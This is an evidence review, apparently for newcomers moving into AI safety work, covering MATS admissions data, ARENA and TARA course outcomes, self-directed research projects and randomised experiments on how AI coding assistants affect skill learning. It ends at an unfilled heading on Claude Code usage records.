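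A referee's field is only a rough guide to the applicant's field. A computer scientist might name a policy professor she once worked for, and many applicants with policy referees were presumably applying to policy tracks. The results therefore don't rule out that a humanities background is a disadvantage in technical work.

MATS also has mentor ratings for the ninth cohort. In its *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*, ten fellows with a referee from the humanities, social science or policy averaged 7.44 out of 10, the same as the other 76. With only ten people, the average could easily be half a point off in either direction. MATS had also admitted all ten, so we can infer little from their ratings about rejected applicants with similar referees.

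MATS grades applicants to its policy and strategy track on analytical communication instead of technical execution. In summer 2026 it made offers to 17 of the 445 people who selected that track, or 3.8%, compared with 6.4% for the empirical track. (Applicants could select several tracks, so some of the 17 may have joined technical projects.) MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that research skill predicted mentors' choices better than analytical communication did, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.66. Mentors shortlisted none of the 91 applicants with low research grades. A lawyer with no research experience would therefore have had little chance even on the track that seems to suit her best.

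Within the empirical track, an applicant's choice of mentors matters a lot. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how strongly each grade was associated with being shortlisted in different areas. For interpretability, mathematics mattered most, followed by research. For work on controlling and overseeing AI systems, software engineering and soft skills mattered most. For evaluations of dangerous capabilities, none of the grades predicted mentors' choices well, and people with better soft skills were slightly less likely to be shortlisted. According to the text, mathematics counted strongly against applicants in control and oversight, but in the table its effect is slightly positive. On these figures, a good communicator who can program would do better to apply for oversight projects than for interpretability ones. The figures are tentative, though, because mentors in each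 area shortlisted only 41 to 60 people.

Collecting courses and programmes seems to help very little. In MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the number of kinds of AI safety activity that applicants listed predicted shortlisting with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. Length of involvement predicted it slightly better, at 0.60. MATS also asked applicants to rank risks from AI by importance and compared their answers with its own ranking. Mentors shortlisted 15.1% of the fifth of applicants who agreed most with that ranking and 3.8% of the fifth who agreed least. Someone new to the field could learn the ranking in a few weeks of reading, much less time than another fellowship would take. But the applicants who agreed may also have had better research skills, so learning the ranking might not help much.

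In the 2026 process, applicants to some empirical projects took a test that depends less on their résumés, in which they read about an imaginary line of research and assessed it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that among the 393 people who took the test, it predicted mentors' choices about as well as the central score did, with an AUC of 0.63. Its rank correlation with the central score was only 0.03, so it measures something the résumé doesn't. A philosopher might be good at judging whether an argument for a research project holds up, but MATS has published no results by background. Mentors also opted in to the test and presumably used its results, which would make it look more predictive than it is.

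### Applying again

About a quarter of applicants to MATS's summer 2026 program had applied before. Mentors shortlisted 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-time applicants, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* At the last stage of the empirical track, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS concludes that the gap narrows substantially by then. The ratio did fall from 2.4 to 1.8, but the difference grew from 9 to 11 percentage points, so mentors evidently still preferred returning applicants.

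The difference between returning and first-time applicants doesn't show that reapplying improves anyone's chances. People who came close the first time are probably more likely to try again, and those rejected quickly may have given up. Returning applicants have also had time to learn more and find out how the application works. MATS didn't record which cohort they applied to before or how far they got, so its data can't separate these explanations. Still, the difference is large enough that one rejection is a poor reason to stop, particularly for someone who reached the later stages.

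### Acceptance rates and the quality of fellows

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to figures that someone from MATS gave in an online discussion. Among people who completed every stage of the 2025 application, the rate was about 7%. MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants for summer 2026, though an offer rate isn't quite the same as an acceptance rate.

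The acceptance rate could have fallen without it becoming harder for good applicants to get in. If 300 people apply for 100 places, the rate is 33%. If another 2,000 people with no realistic chance also apply, it drops to 4.3%, but the same 100 people get in. The real pool has almost certainly gained strong applicants too, so getting in has probably become harder for good applicants. A newcomer would learn more from the acceptance rate for people at her skill level, which MATS hasn't published.

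People in the same discussion disagreed sharply about whether fellows had improved. The person from MATS said that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, had consistently gone up. A critic thought that the typical fellow had become worse, and that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* supports neither view. Across four successive cohorts, average ratings stayed between 7.0 and 7.5 out of 10, and the share of fellows rated 8 or higher stayed at roughly 25% to 35%. However, different mentors take part each time, and if they rate fellows against what they have come to expect, the average could stay flat while the fellows got better or worse.

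## Follow-up data on courses and self-directed projects

MATS's records mostly cover who gets a place. Someone deciding how to spend the next six months also needs to know what happens to people after training, and whether she would do better to start her own project instead of taking a course. Nearly all the follow-up data comes from the organisations that run the programmes, and much of it ends on the last day of the programme.

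### ARENA participants on the last day

ARENA surveyed participants in its fifth to eighth courses before the first day and again on the last day. They rated their own skill in each subject from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). The table shows the average ratings before and after each course, and how many participants had a confirmed full-time position in AI safety by the end, starting within four months.

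| Course | People | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Confirmed positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.9 → 7.5 | 8 |
| ARENA 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4 |
| ARENA 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | None reported |
| ARENA 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 3.0 → 6.0 | 3.7 → 7.3 | 6 |

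That makes 18 positions among 110 people, but few of them can have resulted from the course. All six people in the latest group had their offers before it began, as did most of the eight in spring 2025. Some of the four in autumn 2025 may have been returning to work they already did. There is clearer evidence of a smaller effect. When the eighth course ended, six other people were partway through hiring processes, and ARENA attributes two of those processes to their time there.

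A survey on the last day also misses any job that comes later. Hiring in this field can take many months, so someone who got an interview through ARENA in June might not have an offer until winter. The seventh group reported no confirmed positions, but its members were the most satisfied of the four groups and may have found jobs since.

Self-ratings rose by between 2.4 and 3.6 points in every subject on every course, which is encouraging but hard to interpret. A participant might rate herself 4 at the start, learn enough over five weeks to realise she was really a 2, and then rate herself 6. Her recorded gain would be two points, although by her later standard it would be four. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 described roughly this problem. In the eighth group, a significant minority thought they had underrated themselves at the start, which would exaggerate their gains instead. A short practical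 task before and after the course, marked by someone who didn't know which attempt was which, would avoid both errors.

ARENA publishes no count of participants from outside quantitative fields. The closest category in its lists of occupations is "Other", which covers 15 of 82 participants (five in ARENA 6.0, four in ARENA 7.0 and six in ARENA 8.0). The true number could be higher, since a student or an AI safety worker might have a degree in history, but it may be close to zero. Applicants had to take a coding test, and ARENA's examples of how varied the latest group was are epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. ARENA also says that it is not a true entry-level programme. Its results are about people who could already program, so a philosopher who can't program should not expect the same gains.

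### Finishing the material alone

ARENA's exercises are free online, but participants in the four groups estimated that learning the material alone to the same standard would have taken them an average of 9.3 to 10.8 weeks, compared with four weeks of teaching. The estimated time saved varies a lot by subject. In ARENA 8.0, participants thought reinforcement learning would have taken 3.3 weeks alone, but evaluations only 1.3 weeks, slightly longer than the week they spent on evaluations in the course.

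Career changers seem to need a course least for evaluations, where training in law or psychology helps most. Some participants did want more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including baselines and statistical significance, which were also the harder parts of the opinion test in the first section.

All these estimates assume that people would have finished the material on their own. One participant in ARENA's eighth group said the main benefit was that the program "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. Another, in ARENA 5.0, had tried the material at home and was losing momentum after a week.

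The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught part of ARENA's material in Sydney and Melbourne on 14 Saturdays from March to May 2025, to people who couldn't leave their jobs or studies. It accepted 21 of its 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Participants studied for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes a week outside the Saturday sessions and the final project, or about 11 hours with a full Saturday included.

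On average, the 19 participants who finished TARA put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum on their own at 41.8%, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. If the estimates were accurate, about eight of the 19 would have finished alone. That is a big difference, but the survey left out the two participants who dropped out, and people who have just enjoyed a course may overstate how much they needed it. TARA also skipped reinforcement learning, so participants were comparing the course they had finished with a longer one.

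It isn't clear which part of TARA kept people going. Participants had a partner each week, a remote teaching assistant and a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, which TARA returned with an extra 15 to everyone who attended ten sessions and presented a project. Someone studying alone could copy some of this cheaply, for example by finding a partner and giving a friend $100 to hold until they have published something.

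### What MATS alumni credit

MATS waited longer to survey its alumni. In early to mid 2024, it contacted people from its first four programmes, the last of which was in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 78% were working on AI alignment or control, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent alignment research.

Someone working "independently" may have a good grant or may be unable to find a job. One respondent had applied for AI safety positions for years and found living on short-term grants too stressful. Of the 72 alumni who replied, 56 (78%) said they were doing alignment work. If those replies are 46% of alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and the true share is between 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing alignment work, and 90%, if all of them were. The survey data can't narrow that range, but the share is probably below 78%,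 because people who have left the field have less reason to answer a survey from a programme they attended two years earlier.

Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong. When asked about MATS's effect, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without it. This is weak evidence of how many publications MATS caused, because a respondent could honestly choose "possibly" if she thought there was a one in ten chance that she would otherwise have given up on publishing.

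A later survey, from the third quarter of 2025, received 123 replies, of which MATS analysed 106. According to TARA, more than 450 researchers had been through MATS by then. If that figure counts fellows, at most about 27% of them replied. MATS warns that the survey over-represents engaged and successful alumni.

The survey's employment figures are unreliable because the text and table disagree. The text puts the share of respondents working for an AI safety organisation at 50% to 80% or more, while the table implies about 95%. The table also implies that about 81% work for a frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most advanced models. Some companies could count as both, but it is hard to believe that four in five alumni work for a frontier lab. The publication figures look more plausible. In the two latest groups, 36% of respondents had published, compared with 77% in earlier groups,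 probably because publishing takes time.

MATS also asked alumni how the fellowship had helped them. They mentioned research or technical skill most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger résumé (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). MATS nevertheless concluded that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni name skills less often. That is true only if the résumé, connections and reference counts are added together, which could count the same person three times. In the earlier survey, too, more alumni said that MATS had improved their skills (49%) than that it had given them credentials employers could recognise (38%).

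Someone working alone can build skills and a better résumé through her own projects, but she is much less likely to gain a mentor's reference or a set of colleagues. Those two benefits make up 45 of the 126 mentions, and employers told MATS Research that they trusted references most.

### The argument for starting a project early

People who recommend projects over courses argue that finishing a project teaches newcomers to choose a question, gives employers something to judge, and shows newcomers whether they like the work before they commit much time to it. Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher who replied to tlevin about test scores, gives the most detailed version of this advice in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (2025). He tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each. After that,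 they should work in sprints of one to two weeks and drop any project that isn't clearly going well.

One of his practice exercises shows what a very small project looks like. The newcomer has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, and feeds them all to GPT-2 Small, an old model that runs on modest hardware. She records the model's internal numbers at a middle layer, averages them over each set, and subtracts one average from the other:

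v = average(happy) − average(sad)

Then she adds v to the model's internal numbers while it writes replies to some new prompts, and asks another language model to rate how happy the replies are. If the ratings go up, v is related to happiness. The exercise involves a hypothesis, an intervention and a measurement, and she finds out quickly whether it worked. But Nanda assumes she already knows basic Python and some machine learning, so a lawyer with neither would need lessons first.

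The point about testing fit is the most convincing. Many people who are completely new to interpretability spend a weekend on a small project to apply to work with Nanda at MATS. He expects this to teach them more about whether they want to do such research than reading papers would. A weekend project takes much less time than a bootcamp or the three-month trial in tlevin's argument, so it is worth doing even if it gives only a rough answer.

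Nanda writes that public research is the best credential a newcomer can show employers, whether they did it in a prestigious doctoral programme or alone. MATS similarly advises applicants to do self-directed research and publish what they find. It says its fellows have included policy professionals moving into technical security work, but doesn't say how many. On the same page, MATS also recommends bootcamps such as ARENA and mentored programmes such as SPAR, so its advice doesn't show that it prefers projects to courses.

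The claim that a first project teaches someone to choose research questions is weaker, and Nanda explains why in his guide. He divides research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Someone who writes a faulty script finds out within minutes, but she may not learn for months that her question wasn't worth asking. He therefore tells beginners not to worry about choosing well at first, and to borrow a question from a mentor or slightly extend an existing paper. A first project done this way teaches someone to run and check experiments, but she learns to choose questions much later, if she keeps going.

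### What happened to people who did projects

Apart Research runs weekend research sprints in which teams choose a question and submit a short report. By November 2025 it had held 45 sprints, with more than 5,000 participants and 485 reports. It also counted 105 people who had gone on to its fellowship, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at other organisations. Thirty placements would be 29% of the fellows but 0.6% of the sprint participants. Sprints don't lead quickly to a job for most people, but each takes only a weekend.

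*Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* is one of the fuller accounts of newcomers taking a project from a question to a judged result. Its author, a political scientist who had never done AI safety research or attended a hackathon, organised the hub in six weeks. Most of the 33 people who came on the Friday were also new to AI safety research. They had 48 hours to produce a report of four to eight pages, with expert mentors available all weekend. Twelve stayed until five in the morning to finish, and 25 people submitted 11 projects.

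Judges scored 216 projects from around the world, and six of the 11 from Bogotá came in the top fifth. If Bogotá's projects had been no better than average, a result this good would happen only about 1.2% of the time. But there were 17 hubs, so it was much more likely that at least one would do this well. Two of Bogotá's projects also won prizes, although Apart had reserved three of the six prizes for Latin America. Teams could write about governance as well as technical subjects, so a high score isn't necessarily evidence of technical skill. The scores do suggest that people with little experience can produce respectable work in a weekend when someone is there to advise them. When the organiser wrote, Apart had not yet chosen whom to invite into its research programme.

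TARA's participants had three weeks for their projects. According to TARA, three of the 19 got part-time roles in AI safety directly because of their project experience, and a fourth accepted a place on a research programme. One participant began turning a project into a paper on whether linear probes can remove knowledge of biological weapons from a language model. A linear probe is a simple formula, fitted to a model's internal numbers, that detects whether the model is processing a given subject.

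A researcher doing a project like this would fit the probe on passages that do and don't concern such weapons, which gives her a direction in the model's internal numbers. She would remove that direction while the model runs, then check whether it still answers questions about weapons. She would also test it on ordinary biology, because the result would not be worth much if the model had become worse at everything. TARA's participants included software engineers and machine learning researchers, so the person behind this project was probably not new to programming.

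Projects on ARENA last only a week. Across the four courses, 20 of the 110 participants chose the project week as their favourite part of the curriculum. But when participants in ARENA 5.0, ARENA 6.0 and ARENA 7.0 were asked what they had gained that was most valuable, only six of the 132 gains they named were an impressive final project. They named skills, connections and confidence far more often. This is weak evidence against the argument for projects, because participants answered before any employer had seen their work.

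Other programmes report successes without saying how many people tried. In an announcement of SPAR's showcase, *Register for SPAR Demo Day on Saturday, Dec 13*, Topaz, Baron and Covarrubias (2025) report that the programme's projects have led to full-time job offers and papers at leading machine learning conferences. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement, which should appeal to career changers. EleutherAI, an open research group, ran a summer of volunteer projects that led to at least four workshop papers, the first publication for most of the people involved. The participants who said they were satisfied were those who had finished. BlueDot's count of hundreds of alumni working in the field covers all its courses, so it can't show whether its project sprint does better than its discussion groups.

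Almost all of these people had a mentor, a team or at least a deadline, so the data is evidence for supervised projects. It provides very little evidence about working alone, which is what many career changers imagine when they hear "do a project".

### Beginners without supervision

Critics of the advice to start a project argue that beginners choose poor questions, have nobody to correct them and often give up. Much of the support for this comes from Nanda, who favours projects. He warns that novices often become confident in their ideas well before they learn to doubt the bad ones. He often sees newcomers working on methods that the field has largely moved on from, because the papers they find are a year or two old. Newcomers also commonly repeat existing work.

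A beginner could easily misread the result of the happiness exercise. If the ratings go up after she adds v, it might be because any large disturbance makes GPT-2 write short, vague sentences, which the rating model happens to score as cheerful. She could check by adding a random set of numbers of the same overall size and seeing whether the ratings go up just as much. A supervisor would probably ask about this at their first meeting. Without a supervisor, she might publish the result and learn of the problem from a stranger's comment, or never, because most posts by newcomers get few careful readers.

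She may not need much supervision, though. When Nanda began mentoring, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. BlueDot's project sprint already includes one, which suggests that a programme could offer weekly meetings to many people at fairly low cost.

It is harder to measure how many people give up. The Bogotá teams had just over two people per report. If that is typical, about 1,100 people worked on Apart's 485 reports, or roughly one in five of its participants. Some of the others may never have started. Stopping can also be the right decision, since Nanda wants people to abandon most of their early projects. The concern is people who abandon one project and don't start another, and no programme seems to count them.

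Publishing can be slow even with a mentor. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that over 60% of fellows still saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the fellowship. A newcomer working alone probably won't produce an impressive paper in three months, so a careful blog post about a small result is a better target.

Courses and projects also overlap more than the argument implies. ARENA and TARA both end with a project, and Nanda sends beginners to ARENA's exercises for their first month. The disagreement is about when to stop following a syllabus, which probably depends on a person's background. A software engineer could reasonably begin a project this weekend. A historian who has never programmed needs some structured lessons first, but she should have a small question of her own within a month or two.

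### A comparison that could settle it

People who finish projects already differ from those who don't when they start, so comparing the two groups' careers can't show what effect the projects had. In a hypothetical group of 200 newcomers, 100 are very determined and have a 20% chance of finding a job in the field, whether or not they finish a project. The other 100 have a 5% chance, again regardless of whether they finish. Suppose 80 of the determined people finish a project, and 20 of the others. Of the 100 finishers, 17 find jobs (16 determined people and 1 other), compared with 8 of the 100 who didn't finish (4 from each group). Finishing a project appears to double someone's chances, although it has no effect in this example.

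Savings, free evenings and friends in the field also affect who succeeds, so asking people how determined they are wouldn't be enough to isolate the effect of self-directed projects. The same factors make it hard to measure the effect of courses, and ARENA and MATS also choose people who already look likely to succeed.

A randomised trial would avoid this. An organisation could take everyone who qualifies for a course and randomly assign them to the taught course, a self-chosen project with a weekly hour of mentoring, or a self-chosen project without a mentor. All three groups would get the same number of weeks and amount of money. A year later, the researchers would follow up everyone they had assigned, including those who dropped out early. Excluding them would bring back the original problem, because only the determined people would remain in the project groups.

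A trial that measured whether people got jobs would need about 290 people in each group, more than ten ARENA courses' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. If the trial instead measured scores on a practical research task, marked by people who don't know which group anyone was in, about 63 people per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation. BlueDot could probably recruit that many.

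ARENA could run a cheaper version with the applicants it already has. It received 571 applications for about 30 places on its eighth course, so some applicants near the borderline must be almost impossible to tell apart. ARENA could choose among those by lottery and survey both the winners and the losers a year later. The losers would do other things, including projects, so the comparison would show whether the course helps people more than what they would do without it. That is close to what an applicant wants to know, although ARENA would need several courses to collect enough people.

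Either study would have to deliberately recruit people from non-technical fields. If one in ten participants had a humanities or law degree, a trial with 290 people per group would include only 29 such people in each group, too few to tell whether projects work differently for them.

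## Experiments on learning technical skills with an AI assistant

Anyone running such a trial today would have to decide whether participants could use an AI assistant. With one, a historian who has never programmed may well have a working script by the end of her first afternoon, but she might be no better at writing the next one alone than she was that morning. People often mistake evidence that someone can finish a task with help for evidence that they can do more afterwards without it.

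Several randomised experiments have measured both how much people can finish with an AI assistant and how much they learn. Most results published in 2026 still came from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the experiments probably understate how much a novice can now finish with help. The results on learning may stay accurate for longer, since they depend on what the person does while the assistant works.

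### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio. Participants knew the quiz was coming but were told to work as fast as they could.

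The people with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be due to chance. All 26 of them completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. On the quiz, the group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Anthropic, where the research took place, reports a slightly larger gap, with averages of 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. With so few people, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so the assistant probably reduced learning, but perhaps only by a little. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors.

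Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
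| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it find or check for errors again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people with no assistant, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so their habits may not have caused the difference. For example, the four who kept asking for help with errors may have been the weakest programmers. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to quiz scores, so slowing down doesn't seem to help unless the person is also thinking.

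### People who had the assistant and ignored it

A larger experiment shows that comparisons between habits can be misleading. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave fraction problems to adults recruited online. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, with the solutions already in its prompt. After 11 or 12 problems, the researchers removed it without warning and set three more.

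In the first version, people who had used GPT-5 solved 57% of the last three problems, and people who had worked alone solved 74%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who got fewer than three of the practice problems right, and weak participants could meet that threshold with GPT-5's help. The second version instead screened people with a short test beforehand. Among the 585 people left in the analysis, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%).

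Within the GPT-5 group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The 37 people who had access to GPT-5 but reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access. Those two groups had practised in nearly the same way, so most of the difference is presumably due to the kind of people who choose not to use an assistant. The gap between asking for hints and asking for answers could also partly reflect differences between the people, although all the groups had done about equally well on the three questions beforehand.

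Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to learn, unlike someone hoping to change careers.

### Consultants doing data scientists' work

The experiment whose participants most resemble people entering AI safety from other fields took place at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in spring 2024. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues analysed work by 487 consultants, most of whom had never coded or knew only the basics. A random half got GPT-4 and brief training in using it, and the others got training in using Google and programmers' websites. Each consultant attempted two of three tasks that were too hard for GPT-4 alone: cleaning and merging data in Python, judging a flawed statistical analysis, and predicting football results.

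Consultants with GPT-4 outscored those without it by 49 percentage points on the coding task, 20 on statistics and 18 on prediction. On coding, they came within 14 points of BCG's own data scientists, who worked without AI. The least experienced coders gained the most on coding and statistics.

However, the coding score counted correct steps. Only five of the 167 consultants who submitted the coding task with GPT-4's help got everything right, and nobody without it did. Someone analysing an evaluation can get nine steps out of ten right and still end up with a wrong number.

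Afterwards, all the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and the two groups did equally well. Five questions are a rough measure, and one was just to find the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which many consultants presumably knew already. The consultants who had used GPT-4 were also worse at judging its limits. For each of four problems that GPT-4 could not solve, they put its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the others did.

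In its own account, BCG answered "an unequivocal yes" to the question of whether the technology could expand what workers are able to do. That is fair if it means that workers could finish the tasks. Most of the researchers worked for BCG, one worked for OpenAI, and Wiles was a paid consultant to BCG, but they still reported that the consultants they studied didn't seem to have learned anything.

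### Tutors that hold back the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether pupils would learn better from a more restrained assistant. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment consisted of four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Some of the nearly 1,000 pupils practised mathematics with a version of GPT-4 that worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others used a version with instructions meant to protect learning.

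*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early summary, reports that the ordinary version raised pupils' practice scores by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. When the researchers took GPT-4 away, pupils who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than pupils who had never had either. The guarded version avoided most of this harm, but its users still did only about as well as they would have without AI, despite their much higher practice scores. Pupils also overestimated how well they were learning with AI, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*.

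Programming students had a similar experience with a tutor called IRIS, which gives advice without revealing the solution. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes a study that compared it with a general chatbot and with no AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercises and felt less frustrated than the students without AI, but neither learned more.

*AI Cosmos*, an October 2026 trial, is more encouraging. Its 54 learners each used one of three assistants: an unrestricted one, a tutor that withheld complete solutions, or AI Cosmos, which also withheld them but added a workbench for running and debugging code. Learners who used AI Cosmos improved most between the tests, whether they had started with low or high scores. Since the tutor and AI Cosmos both withheld solutions, any difference between them most likely comes from being able to run and debug code. But each group had fewer than 20 people,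 and the researchers were testing their own system. Nobody learned without AI, so the trial can't show that AI Cosmos works better than a textbook.

The largest reported gain was in a skill outside computing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, enough to move an average person to about the 84th percentile. The participants did all the practising themselves. A newcomer could do the same by writing her own analysis and asking an assistant to criticise it, though nobody has shown that the gain carries over to programming.

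### Coding agents

Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further than chat assistants do, because an agent edits the files itself and leaves the person even less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game with either an agent or a chatbot that offered only short, generic pieces of code. Students who used the agent built more accurate games in less time but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Those who knew little about web programming built games as accurate as the experts' but understood them less well.

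Next, everyone had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did about as well as the others, and perhaps slightly better, because they started from better code. They did worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first game, but that adjustment is hard to interpret because the agent had made their first games better. So having used an agent to write a script may not be a handicap for someone who only wants to extend it.

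*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 55 first-year students who wrote three short programs in C. Students with ChatGPT scored 89% on the programs, against 69% for those with web search. On questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% against 53% straight afterwards, and 39% against 52% two days later. The gap barely changed, so the ChatGPT group seems to have learned less at the time rather than forgotten faster. However, some questions were about details of the submitted code, and people remember code better if they wrote it.

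Not every experiment has found that AI assistance impairs learning. *It's Complicated* (2026) describes one with 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. An AI code generator improved their work during practice but made no significant difference to their scores on tests taken immediately afterwards and a week later. With so few children, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Background still matters when an AI writes all the code. Thorgeirsson (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, gave 100 students programming tasks that they could complete only by describing what they wanted. Students who wrote well did better, which is encouraging for humanities graduates, but so did students with more computer science knowledge. These findings are correlational, so they don't show that either skill caused the better performance.

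### What people learn from errors

Shen and Tamkin think the assistant's users learned less because they met fewer errors. The typical participant with the assistant hit one error, compared with three for the typical participant without it. Fixing some of those errors taught participants concepts that the quiz covered. In Trio, for example, a programmer has to write "await" before certain functions. If she forgets, the function never runs and Python prints a warning. Working out why teaches her the difference between creating a job and running it. When an assistant writes "await" in the right place, she gets no practice in noticing when it is missing, including when the assistant leaves it out.

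This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't randomly vary how many errors people ran into. The BCG results also count against a simple version of it, because consultants without GPT-4 struggled far more than those who had it but learned no more. On the coding task, they finished 63 points below the data scientists, so many were probably stuck on problems they couldn't solve. People seem likely to learn from errors only when they know enough to fix them.

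Some errors are hardly worth fixing without help. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, participants without AI lost time to basic Python mistakes unrelated to Trio, so the researchers added hints about them to the main study. A beginner could reasonably let an assistant install her software and correct her punctuation, while saving her effort for errors in the part she is trying to learn.

These findings matter less if a newcomer will always have an AI assistant that is nearly always right, because she may then rarely need the skills tested without one. But she will still have to decide whether to believe its output, which requires finding errors, and Shen and Tamkin's participants who used AI fell furthest behind on that skill.

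The experiments don't show how these effects develop over a career change. Apart from the consultants and the youngest beginners, most participants in the programming experiments had some programming experience, and the largest classroom trial involved school pupils. Most tests took place between a few minutes and a week after the practice. Someone who delegates everything to the assistant in her first week might become curious in her second month, or be unable to follow her own project by then.

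*Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a semester-long randomised trial in an introductory programming course, reports that brief instruction led students to write prompts better suited to learning. Better prompts don't guarantee better learning, but a course such as BlueDot's could easily add a similar lesson.

### Two ways to analyse the same evaluation

Suppose a lawyer and a historian, both new to programming, each have results from the opinion test in the first section. Their file has 400 rows, two for each of 200 questions, showing which letter the model chose with and without the user's opinion. They want to know how often the answer changed. (The figures are again invented.)

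The lawyer gives the file to a coding agent and asks for the percentage. Within ten minutes, the agent writes and runs a script and gives her the answer, 32%, with a neat chart.

The historian asks for the same script, but before running it she asks the agent to explain each line, then makes a test file of five questions, few enough to check by hand. In two of them the model chose the same letter both times, and in a third it switched from C to B. In the fourth, one reply contained no letter, and in the fifth, neither reply did. She predicts that the script will count one change, but it counts three.

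She asks why. The script counts a change whenever the two letters aren't equal. A blank isn't equal to B, and in the software most people use to analyse data in Python, a blank isn't even equal to another blank, so the script counted both questions with missing letters as changes.

Now she has to decide how to interpret a missing letter. If the model stops giving a definite answer once the user states an opinion, that might be mild sycophancy or reasonable caution. The agent can code either interpretation, but she has to defend her choice, and her training in reading ambiguous sources is useful here.

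In the full file, 30 of the 200 questions have a missing letter. The script counted all 30 as changes, along with 34 real ones, giving 64 out of 200, or 32%. Without those 30 questions, the rate is 34 out of 170, or 20%. If she keeps them, the true rate could be from 17% (34 out of 200) to 32%, depending on how she classifies them. She reports 20% and gives the range. The lawyer didn't know about the range and reported 32%, the top of it.

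A good agent today might well notice the blanks and ask how to handle them. The lawyer would then get the right answer, but she couldn't tell that case from the other one.

No experiment has tested the historian's exact routine. The closest evidence comes from two people in Shen and Tamkin's study who got code first and then asked about it, which is too few to prove much. Bergh and Vassar also cite research showing that people often remember more when they produce or recall information themselves, and predicting an output is one way to do that. The routine might take an hour instead of ten minutes. If the lawyer has a deadline and an experienced colleague who will check the script, her way is sensible. Many career changers have no such colleague and need to be able to catch the blanks themselves.

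## Usage records and field tests of non-programmers working with AI agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Unlike participants in the learning experiments, these people were doing their own work, and many had jobs outside software. If the lawyer who reported 32% had thanked the agent and closed the window, her session could well have counted as a success in this study.

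### How a model rated the users

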